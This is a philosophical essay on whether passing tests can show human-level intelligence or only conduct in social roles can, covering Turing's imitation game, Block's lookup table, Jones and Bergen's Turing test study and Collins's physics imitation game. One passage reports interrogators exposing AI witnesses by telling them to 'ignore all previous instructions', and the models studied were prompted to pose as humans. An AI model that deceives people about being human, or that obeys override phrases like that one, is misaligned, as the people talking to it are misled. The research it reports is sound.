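# Whether passing tests can show human-level intelligence, or only filling human roles can

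## The question and the two answers to it

Human-level intelligence is general intellectual ability comparable to that of people. Researchers mostly check whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has it by giving the system tests, such as exams, puzzles, programming problems and conversations with a judge. Some philosophers and critics of AI research think that tests cannot show this, whatever the scores, because people show their intelligence in long undertakings among other people, such as governing, writing poetry or bringing up a child. Others think that enough tests of the right kind would be sufficient.

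Suppose a system gets full marks on every politics exam that any university sets. A woman who has governed a country for ten years might well fail several of those exams. She has pushed budgets through a hostile parliament and dropped the policy that won her the first election, and half the country thinks she ruined it. Does the system have the abilities she has? It answers questions about her work better than she could, but other people wrote those questions and knew what a good answer would look like.

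Arguing about this question requires a few defined terms. A task is a piece of work whose goal, materials and standard of success are set before it starts, such as answering an examination question or translating a contract by Friday. A test battery is a set of tests chosen to cover a broad ability together. A role is a lasting position among other people, such as parent, minister or shopkeeper, with duties that others can hold the person to.

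The definition of human-level intelligence leaves open what should count as showing it, and psychology does not settle the question. Sternberg reports in *What Is Intelligence and What Are the Big Questions about It?* that after a century of attempts, no single definition of intelligence is universally accepted. One reason may be that "intelligent" is a term of praise as well as a description. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that to call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it desirable. If they are right, some of the disagreement about machines is about what to value, and experiments will not resolve that part.

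### The role argument

The view that tests cannot settle the question rests on what can be called the role argument: people show intelligence by pursuing significant goals over a long time in social life, and so passing tests does not show it. In steps:

1. People show their intelligence in large aims that they carry on for years among other people.
2. In such undertakings nobody hands over the problems ready made, the person may revise the aim itself along the way, and other people can dispute what counts as success.
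3. Whoever sets a test fixes the problem, the aim and the standard of success in advance.
4. So passed tests, however many, do not show the intelligence that people show in those undertakings.

Premise 2 has good support from people who were not thinking about machines. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called the kind of problems that public planners face "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, which have solutions. *Wicked Problems* lists ten characteristics from their work, and several fit the premise closely. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, no rule for when to stop working on it, and no ultimate test of its solutions, which are good or bad rather than true or false. Lavi (2025), in *Ill-Structured Problems and Problem Structuring*, similarly teaches engineering students that people have to negotiate the criteria for a good solution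 to a real-world problem.

A minister who sets out to shorten hospital waiting lists, for example, may find after two years that the lists are long because old patients have nowhere to live when they leave the ward, and that she has been working on the wrong problem. If she then turns to housing and the lists are no shorter by the next election, people can reasonably disagree about whether she succeeded.

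Common definitions of machine intelligence leave out her change of aim. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the assumption behind this the instrumentality thesis: intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and judging which ends are worth having is a separate ability. They suggest that this second ability could equally count as a form of intelligence, though they present this as a choice of values. A critic of the role argument can therefore easily accept premise 2 and deny that it matters. If the minister's turn to housing was a change of ultimate goal, the critic can say it showed wisdom or decency, which the tests were not meant to measure. This reply is weaker if she always wanted healthier old people and only discovered that focusing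 on waiting lists was a poor way to achieve that. In that case she reasoned about means, which is intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition too, and a test with a fixed aim would still have missed it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a test can differ from the thing it is evidence of and still be good evidence. An optician's chart predicts fairly well who can read a road sign, though reading single letters off a lit board is not an everyday task. The role argument needs a further premise, that someone or something can be strong on problems with everything fixed without being strong on problems with nothing fixed. This is somewhat true of people, since some brilliant examinees struggle to run a department. The gap may be a good deal wider in machines. Opticians can rely on the chart because they have long experience of human eyes, but they could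 learn little from it about a camera built to recognise opticians' charts.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

People who make the role argument may mean either of two things. The constitutive claim is that taking part in social roles is part of what human-level intelligence is. If so, the system with perfect marks in politics lacks human-level intelligence because it holds no role, and passing more tests would not change that. The evidential claim is that intelligence could exist without roles, but only conduct in roles gives good enough evidence of it. In that case, the system might be as able as the woman who governed for ten years, but its examiners can't tell whether it is.

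One clear case of an intelligent being without a role would refute the constitutive claim, but not the evidential claim. To refute that one, an opponent has to find a test whose results reliably predict how the tested system will do in a role.

Both claims differ from a third, which is easily taken for one of them: that nobody acquires intelligence without a social upbringing. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, believed this about people. "The isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", runs a passage that Quotewise's *Alan Turing* reproduces; such a man needs some twenty years among others, absorbing their techniques. Turing (1948), in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory, accordingly had machines learning in somewhat the way that children do. But a claim about where an ability comes from leaves open how to detect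 it. A woman who learned arithmetic from her family and her teachers can sit an arithmetic paper alone in a locked room, and the paper is a perfectly good test of her arithmetic. One could also argue that a system trained on an enormous body of human writing has absorbed other people's techniques already, though by an odd route. (Some sociologists hold a cousin of Turing's view about knowledge, that people acquire it only by living among those who have it.)

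### The person without the role

One objection to the constitutive claim is that a mathematician who has no children and has never written poetry or stood for office can still be obviously intelligent. A defender can fairly reply that she is still a colleague, a tenant and a daughter, since the claim is that intelligence involves roles of some kind, not those of parent, poet or politician in particular.

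If she were shipwrecked alone on an island, she would have no duties that anyone could hold her to. She could still work out how to collect rainwater and prove things about prime numbers. But the constitutive claim as it stands implies that she would fall below human-level intelligence when she was shipwrecked and regain it when a ship picked her up. I doubt anyone has ever believed that about a castaway.

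The natural reply is that she *could* take up a role. If she were back among people, she would be a colleague again within the week. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim: human-level intelligence now includes the capacity to hold roles, rather than actually holding them. History suggests that the change is right. A 1918 law first allowed women to sit in the British House of Commons, which changed who could hold the role without making anyone more intelligent.

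Once the claim is about capacity, an AI system's lack of any office, family or shop no longer counts against it. The system might have the capacity but no occasion to use it, like the castaway, or like a woman with a gift for politics in 1850. Everyone is so sure of the castaway and so unsure of the machine because she held roles before the wreck, and other people much like her hold them all the time. A new kind of machine has not held such roles, and neither has anything much like it. That difference is real, but it is a difference in evidence, so the constitutive claim has become the evidential one.

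A defender could require only that the castaway once held roles. She would then still count as intelligent on the island because she had been a daughter and a student. But it's hard to see why those past roles should matter except that they made her what she is, which is the claim about upbringing again. Someone is also free to define "human-level intelligence" as a kind of social participation. The castaway would then no longer have it, and whether the machine can do what she can would remain an open question.

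### Three replies on behalf of tests

The evidential claim is harder to dislodge, and its opponents have three ways of going about it.

The sampling reply is that a wide sample of tasks supports a conclusion about the whole range it comes from, much as a pollster learns about a country from a thousand of its voters. Turing relied on something like this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed a test by conversation and wrote that question and answer seemed suitable for introducing almost any field of human endeavour. But a pollster has a list of the voters, and test designers have no such list of what people do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that nobody in AI has bothered to characterise what people do, and that tests cover only what is easy to measure. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level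 breadth.) If the hard-to-measure part differs from the rest, a bigger sample of the easy part won't reveal the difference. Premise 2 adds a further difficulty, because finding the problem is not a task in the sense given above, so no sample of tasks, however large, would include it.

The decomposition reply is that a role consists of tasks, so testing the tasks tests the role. A minister reads briefs, chairs meetings, drafts speeches and bargains with colleagues, and on this view testing a system on each of these tests it on the whole job. Much work does fit this description, but the tests seem to leave out deciding which tasks to do this morning and noticing the one that is on nobody's list. Bachman, in *Why AGI is impossible*, agrees that most professions involve many tasks, but still distinguishes competence at tasks from the ability to replace a whole profession. Defenders of the reply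 can answer that setting priorities is one more skill and that somebody could write a test for it. Perhaps so, but the test would have to list the morning's options, and whoever wrote the list would have done part of the work.

Under the extension reply, testers place a system in the role and score it there, which makes the role one more test. This reply concedes the most to the role argument, since it treats conduct in roles as the thing to look at. It also has the best chance of answering the evidential claim, because a system that ran a business well for five years would have supplied the evidence that the claim requires. The difficulty is choosing a score beforehand. Profit would be roughly right for a shop, but nobody can name a measure for a government that all sides would accept. If observers instead watch for ten years and then argue, as they do about politicians, they may learn a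 lot about the system's intelligence, but they are no longer giving it a test in the sense of premise 3.

Bachman argues that models will never master every human intellectual task, because the signals about what counts as good work are inconsistent in too many areas. On this view, a useful definition of AGI should cover only tasks on which professionals agree about good and bad performance. That would make the milestone measurable, but it would also exclude government and poetry, so a system could reach the milestone without affecting the role argument.

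### Smith-Ruiu on tasks

Two writers have published arguments close to the role argument, though neither gives it in the form above. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu, in The Hinternet's *AGI is impossible* (2025), starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task that a human can. He thinks anyone who believes in such a system must have an "extremely impoverished sense" of what a task is. He expects machines to speak Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, soon, but there are also villages whose speech may or may not be Karakalpak, and households with a dialect of their own. His best example is a pair of five-year-old twins who start calling cows "bows" because of what it does to their mother's face. The twins are not solving a problem, and what they are doing has no name and had not been identified by anyone before they did it. He thinks most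 of what people wish to do is like that.

This example vividly supports one part of premise 2, that nobody supplies the problems in advance. It supports premise 1 much less, because the joke about the cows takes an afternoon and serves no large aim, and the twins have no role other than being sons.

In a follow-up in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu made two admissions. He now thought that defenders of AGI really mean a system that could *learn* to perform any intellectual task a human could do, so it need not already know Karakalpak. This is the castaway's defence used for the other side, since both fall back on what someone could do instead of what they do. He also granted that he had let the word "intellectual" drop out of the definition halfway through his first essay. He did not change his mind on the larger point. "Human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks", he wrote; they wish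 to make a name for themselves, or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. He cites a boy, full of nerves and joy, who had just won a world competition in adding four-digit numbers, and says the feat had at least as much to do with the boy's hormones as with his neurons.

That surely explains why the boy entered, but it explains less well what the competition measured. His joy accounts for the hours of practice, but a clock and an answer sheet are still enough to measure how fast he adds. A person may need a motive to achieve something without that motive being part of the ability the achievement shows, and Smith-Ruiu gives little reason to think otherwise. His essays do establish that a list of tasks leaves out much of human life, but one can accept this and still think the list is a decent description of human *intelligence*.

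Ethan McCoy Rogers, a reader, replied to Smith-Ruiu in the comments at The Hinternet that a speaker of all possible languages was probably a straw man. Rogers had in mind a machine that matches some particular human. Smith-Ruiu asked whether that human would be chosen at random, and what would happen if the person chosen spoke only Karakalpak. Rogers guessed that the choice would follow market demand and fall on a mid-level office worker who spoke a few major languages. His objection is fair, and it also applies to roles. No single person has been minister, poet, parent and shopkeeper with distinction, so a standard that required a machine to fill all of those positions would exclude every human too.

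### Vallor on understanding

Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, comes closer to the constitutive claim. Her essay *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep* (Noema, February 2021) discusses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. "Understanding is not an act but a labor", she writes. She calls that labour "a sustained, social project", in which people build and repair the connections that hold their world together. She argues that GPT-3 performed without this labour, because it had no history and began afresh with every prompt. She contrasts a songbird that mimics a lullaby with a new father who sings, out of tune, a variation on the one his mother sang to him, because only the father's song draws on a shared past.

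She denies that she is "moving the goalposts". Understanding, which she sees as a lifelong social labour, is in her view a working part of human intelligence, and without it intelligence fails in precisely the ways that GPT-3 failed. Her main evidence is an essay on machine consciousness that GPT-3 wrote at the request of the philosopher Raphaël Millière, in which it reversed its position every few sentences. *Re*, a reply by the blogger Idiomdrottning, dismisses her argument as "empty semantics". That would be fair if she had only defined understanding as social and then observed that a machine on its own lacks it. But she also says what goes wrong without the labour, which gives her claim content and leaves it open to counterevidence. Language models of 2026 rarely lose the thread of a short essay in that way, and nobody would say that they learned to keep it by joining in a lifelong social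 project. Either they have begun to take part in the labour, or keeping a consistent position in an essay never required it.

Vallor can still say that a consistent page of text was only ever a sign of understanding, and that what counts is holding a position for years under questions from the people one lives with. That seems right for the example of the father and the lullaby. But she would then need new evidence that later systems fail, because the failures she listed were GPT-3's. She also allows that machines may one day join people in understanding, and says GPT-3 will then be a footnote.

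One can keep her emphasis on time and drop the social part. Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that breadth of tasks is not a foundation for intelligence. They instead require a system to generate new categories, reconcile them by giving reasons, and sustain an identity over time. The last requirement is roughly what one expects of a student who says on Monday that the Earth is round and on Tuesday that it isn't quite. She understands something only if she can account for the change, for example by explaining that she has since learned about the flattened poles. This too is a constitutive claim, about what intelligence is, but the castaway easily meets the requirement. Wang and Ji describe sustaining as testable, and it seems to be. An examiner could come back every month for a year, ask about the same subjects and demand reasons for each change of mind, without anyone having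 to give the system a role.

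## Turing's imitation game and what a conversation can test

The first version of Turing's game has three human players. A man and a woman sit in one room, an interrogator sits in another, and they exchange typed messages. The interrogator has to work out which one is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help, but saying that she is the woman does little good because the man can say the same. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaces "Can machines think?" with that question, since Turing considered the original too meaningless to discuss. Researchers today usually play a simpler version, called the Turing test, in which a machine and a person both claim to be human and the interrogator has to pick the person.

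Players in the imitation game type their answers so that their physical traits don't affect the judgment. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, and he saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. He thought questions could cover almost any human pursuit, which makes the game the first form of the sampling reply. His example questions are about poetry, addition and chess.

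The rules hide the witnesses' bodies and also exclude any test of what they can do outside the conversation. Witnesses may brag as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". If a witness claims to have run a hospital for ten years, the interrogator can ask how she did it but can't go and look at the hospital.

Turing also saw that a machine might think and still lose the game, because it might think very differently from a person. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, whereas a machine could give itself away by being too fast and accurate. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets it wrong by a hundred. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, considers such mistakes central to the game, which he reads as a test of normal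 rather than exceptional intelligence. If he is right, a machine that adds perfectly has to hide that ability to win.

### Dennett's quick probe

Turing said little about why a short conversation should be enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied an argument in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). Its main premise, which he called the quick-probe assumption, is that nothing could win the game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. The interrogator may ask anything and follow up any answer, so the machine's builders can't prepare it only for the questions it will get. They have to prepare it for nearly everything, and a machine prepared that broadly has the wide competence the interrogator was looking for.

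Dennett compared this with a mock test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain dish of pike dumplings for lunch. A city that passes will almost certainly have much else to offer. But if a small town's chamber of commerce learns what is on the list, it can rent a cheap Rembrandt and hire a cook. Dennett insisted on the unrestricted game because builders who knew the topic in advance could prepare a machine for that topic alone.

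The argument depends on an interrogator who uses the freedom that the rules allow. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses Dennett's 2023 distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary person chatting with a machine may never try to expose its weaknesses, while an expert will look for them immediately. Rapaport concludes that the Turing test is a family of similar tests rather than a single one. He also points out that Turing likened the game to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it like a parrot. An examiner who doesn't ask about the subject would learn very little about the student's understanding of it.

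### A table of stored answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that even the most aggressive interrogator could not expose. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has and prints the next line. It would answer every question as a sensible person might, but only by looking up the answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses the case to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

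Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, repeated the objection in February 2026. He was commenting on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which discussed a claim in *Nature* that machines already have general intelligence. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could handle any exchange through a keyboard, but only its programmers would be intelligent.

How large is large enough? A conversation of 1,000 characters takes up about two short paragraphs. If the alphabet has 100 symbols, counting capitals, digits and punctuation, then each position has 100 possibilities and the number of different strings is

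100^1000 = (10^2)^1000 = 10^2000.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. With 100 possible characters, there are 100^40, or 10^80, strings of 40 characters, so a table that stored each of them on its own atom would need roughly every atom in the observable universe.

This count is a little unfair to Block, because nearly all those strings are gibberish and his programmers would leave them out. Suppose instead that only two characters, on average, could sensibly come next at each point, and that the interrogator types half of the text. The table needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only the interrogator's 500 characters multiply the number of entries. That still leaves 2^500 entries, or about 10^150, which is 10^70 for every atom. A suspicious interrogator may also type gibberish on purpose, so the table would need replies to some of that too.

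The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied to Block in "The Turing Test as Interactive Proof" (2007) that no lookup table anyone could store would pass a test of reasonable length, so a machine that does pass must be producing its answers in some more compact way. Maudlin calls the objection about size "true but beside the point", because the table was meant to show that good behaviour without intelligence is possible in principle, and it does so whatever its size.

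Whether a machine that nobody could build can count against Turing's test depends on whether winning the game defines intelligence or is only evidence of it. If it is a definition, one conceivable machine that wins without being intelligent is enough to refute it. edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, a course text by Block, presents Turing's proposal as a definition of this kind. If winning is only evidence, the machines that matter are those that might actually be playing. Similarly, a footprint in the snow is good evidence that somebody walked past, even though someone could have made it with a boot on a long stick. Turing's own words fit the second reading better, since he set the question of definition aside and offered the game in its place.

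*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, tries to save even the definition by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. An interrogator could test this by asking the machine about news that broke after the programmers finished the table. But a woman who had spent the past year in a sealed room couldn't answer either, and the table could contain the sentence in which she says so. If the interrogator then told her the news, she would discuss it, and so would the machine, because the table has a reply to every piece of news an interrogator might type. Block's conceptual point therefore seems to survive.

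Shieber's reply rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't rule out small, unintelligent programs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that uses simple rules to turn the user's sentences back into questions, needs hardly any storage and still fools some people. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which the other side denies.

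He makes a better argument in the same thread. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that many people have been making things that look like apples, a glance is no longer enough. Likewise, if a large team of engineers has built a machine to produce humanlike text, its text is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a stranger. This is the same problem as with the chamber of commerce, and it doesn't depend on look-up tables. It is also a reason to look closely at how machines have won.

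### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026) published the best-known result, first released in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Each message could be at most 300 characters long, and the median conversation had eight messages, including the interrogator's.

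The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1, and ELIZA. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the machine for the human half the time.

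| Machine witness | Persona | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four, more often than it needed to pass. Without the persona, it lost nearly two games in three. Even that result would have met Turing's forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) rightly warns against treating this forecast as Turing's criterion, which was that the interrogator should be wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman.

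The interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61 per cent of games, and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

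Small talk is very different from Dennett's probe. He can reply that the questions could have been about anything, so GPT-4.5 had to be ready for chess problems too, just as a restaurant has to keep every cupboard clean if the inspector may open any of them. That is a fair point about GPT-4.5's abilities, which clearly go well beyond chat, but the win is poor evidence of them. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge without the persona and lost, so the result changed because of a description of how to come across.

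Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. It tests whether a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, which explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people. They also note that the human witnesses, unlike the winning models, were not told to behave like an introverted nineteen-year-old. They resist the idea that the models won by superficial tricks alone, because a machine in this game has to seem more human than an actual person, not merely plausible.

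The persona also bears on the role argument's claim that large undertakings don't come with the problem already defined. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They did most of the work of figuring out that seeming human in 2025 meant sounding young, shy and a little bored. Bergen makes much the same observation in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

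### Longer games and other judges

To address the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran the game again with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation rose to 22 messages, and both models with the persona passed again. Among Prolific participants, LLaMA-3.1's share was 65 per cent in the short games and 56 per cent in the long ones, while ELIZA's was 27 per cent and 17 per cent. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but differences of this size between two groups could easily be chance, and the number of messages in a game had no detectable effect on accuracy.

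Other formats have given mixed results. *Who are you?* describes a two-minute version with more than 1.5 million players, who correctly identified a machine in 60 per cent of games. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real group discussions with ones generated by language models, and picked the real one 61 per cent of the time. Machines do much worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged no system human more than 38 per cent of the time, while they judged real speakers human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Turing would not have counted this against the machines, since he used typed messages so that tones of voice could not help the interrogator. Neither *The Collective Turing Test* nor *Human or Machine?* found that the length of the exchange made a significant difference.

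The choice of judge matters much more. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, had computer programs pick the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89 per cent. So the conversations contained differences that people missed. GPTZero measures how probable the words are, not whether they make sense. It was right in only 59 per cent of the games with ELIZA, while Claude was right in all of them. The persona cut Claude's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent but hardly changed GPTZero's.

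A statistical detector can spot GPT-4.5's phrasing and undergraduates can't, but it would be odd to revise our estimate of its intelligence because of either result. Both results depend partly on which clues the judge happens to notice, and many of those clues have little to do with ability.

### Five minutes and ten years

In five minutes, an interrogator could learn quite a lot about the minister who began with hospital waiting lists and ended up working on housing. The interrogator could ask why she changed course, or describe a similarly muddled plan from another country and see whether she spots what is wrong with it. Her answers would be evidence of intelligence, and a machine that gave equally good answers would deserve equal credit. Jones and Bergen's interrogators seldom asked questions like these.

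The interrogator could not find out whether the witness would have noticed the housing problem without a hint, because describing the problem already picks out the facts that matter. In the ministry, those facts lay scattered among thousands of others for two years. The interrogator also could not find out whether the witness keeps working at an aim after the first three attempts fail, or drops it when it should. The last of these is partly a matter of character, and one can leave it out of intelligence without much loss. Noticing the housing problem is harder to leave out, because it was reasoning about means.

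People use conversations to judge long undertakings in job interviews and in the viva voce that Turing discusses, but there the conversation helps them interpret a record. An employer can telephone the candidate's previous employer, and the examiners at a viva have the thesis. The interrogator in the imitation game has no record, and the machine is instructed to lie about its past.

An imitation game in which the interrogator wrote to both witnesses every week for ten years would be a far better probe than any that researchers have tried; Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or several hours as a next step. The interrogator could ask in March what became of the plan from January, and a witness without a lasting memory would soon struggle to answer. But the machine would have to invent a life and keep its details straight, while the human witness could simply report hers. If the machine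 had really spent those ten years running a shop, it would have to conceal that, or at least conceal that a machine had done it. The ten-year game would therefore be an excellent test of sustained fiction, which surely takes intelligence, but it would not provide the same kind of evidence as ten years of running something.

### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In papers from around 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed removing the test's restriction to words. In his Total Turing Test, the candidate is a robot that has to do everything people can do, with objects and other people as well as in conversation. Nobody should be able to tell it from a person by its behavior, even over a lifetime. Harnad thought that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's interactions with the things the words stand for, so a machine that only typed might not mean anything by what it typed.

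Whether a test should include the body is a separate question from whether it should last a lifetime. A woman who loses the use of her hands is no less intelligent afterwards, which supports Turing's decision to leave the body out of the test, even if Harnad is right that people need bodies to learn what words mean. One can also test bodily skill by itself without waiting a lifetime. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* mentions an "embodied Turing test", in which AI models must handle the physical world as skilfully as their living counterparts do.

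The test bears on the role argument because it lasts a lifetime. A robot that passed would have had jobs and neighbours, and people would have held it to its promises. Nobody would have selected its problems beforehand. This takes the extension reply as far as it can go, by putting the candidate in every role that a human life contains, and it would supply all the evidence that the evidential claim requires.

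Harnad's proposal is hard to call a test, though, because it fixes the standard in advance but not the problems or the aims, and the result would not be known until about the end of the robot's life. An ordinary test is useful because it is much shorter than whatever it predicts. Anyone judging the robot after five years would have to infer the rest of its life from them, which is the sampling reply again, with a much better sample than eight messages. The standard is also a strange one for a role. Patients on a waiting list want a minister who shortens it, and they have no reason to want her to work at a human pace. A robot that shortened it faster than any person could would reveal that it was a machine, like the machine in Turing's game that adds too well.

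## The sociologist who passed as a physicist

In 2006 a group of physicists judged an imitation game played only by people. The impostor was Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who studies how scientists come to agree. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. From the mid-1990s he went to almost every conference and workshop they held, and for about ten years he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee and dinner, but he couldn't do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors.

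*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to another specialist and to Collins, who is a sociologist. Nine more specialists read both sets of answers without names and had to say which came from the physicist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. *Nature* reported this under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins says it wasn't a hoax, because he understood his own answers.

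The two wrong verdicts mean little, since two people tossing coins would both pick Collins a quarter of the time. The seven undecided judges are more impressive, because they knew that one of the two was Collins and were looking for him. But the test's restrictions helped him. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reports that the questioner asked nothing mathematical and nothing personal, such as what the contestants' doctoral supervisors used to wear. The organisers also edited out obvious signs of style. Removing style is much like Turing's use of typed messages, but banning mathematics is harder to defend because mathematics is part of a physicist's job.

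### Talking physics and doing it

Collins had what he and his colleague Robert Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialist field, gained by talking at length with the people who work in it. They call the ability to do the field's work contributory expertise. A working physicist has both, but Collins had only the fluency. He claims that it let him understand the work and make reasonable technical judgements about it. He thinks managers of technical projects and scientists who review other people's papers are often in a similar position.

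This kind of fluency involves much more than using the right words. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced its noise to the level the big machines needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, which the big machines would need. It hadn't. He then asked whether some noise might depend on power recycling. "Of course", said Barish, though he thought that dealing with such noise would take boring hard work and that it posed no threat in principle.

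Nobody had prompted Collins to raise that question. He got the worry from a disaffected LIGO scientist's complaints, but he saw where it fitted in an argument he seemed to have lost. This is better evidence of understanding than the seven answers, and it looks more like what the minister did when she noticed the housing problem.

In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, the reviewer was unconvinced. The two sociologists had defended the ban on mathematics by saying that many physicists don't need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a fluent sociologist, because experience with data and instruments would matter more than knowing which issues the specialists cared about.

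### Blind people, sighted people and a second physics test

Collins and Evans then used the imitation game to test whether the fluency really comes from immersion in a group's talk. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. If talk is what matters, blind people should be better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. In one set of games, sighted judges questioned blind people who were pretending to be sighted. In the other, the roles were reversed. Collins says that the blind pretenders did much better. He and Evans had expected to find a point at which talk was no longer enough, and they were surprised not to find it. Earlier games about colour blindness and perfect pitch had given similar results. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues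 found that judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people without that socialisation.

Most of these results compare groups, so we can learn little from them about any one person. In 2015 Collins took a second physics test, partly to see how much he had forgotten, since he now went to about one meeting a year. A Cardiff physicist set eight new questions. The other participants were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers, who didn't know who had written each answer, gave it between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

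| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew his work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins close to their own colleagues and far above the astronomers. That partly answers Physics World, although explaining a point well is different from refereeing a paper. The markers who knew nothing of the field gave everybody about the same score, so the test works only with expert judges. However, one of two non-specialist physicists from another university scored Collins lower than the gravitational-wave physicists, giving him 19 and them 25. Collins suspects that his style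 gave him away.

Collins's most interesting mistake was about why a detector should be built underground. He wrote mainly about wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the right answer ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since decided that the serious problem was tiny seismic ripples in the ground. Collins thought the physicists had got it wrong, and he offers the episode as a model of what happens to people who stop mixing with a community. But he also quotes a 2011 article that explains the newer view, and anyone who had read it could have given the right answer in 2015 without mixing with physicists.

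### A pass without the job

Collins held no post in physics and had no duties on the detector. If understanding a practice required holding a role in it, he should have failed the test, so his success counts against the constitutive claim. A defender can reply that he did have a role among the physicists, as the sociologist who was always there. But then almost anyone who regularly spent time with physicists would have a role, and the claim would no longer require a physicist's duties.

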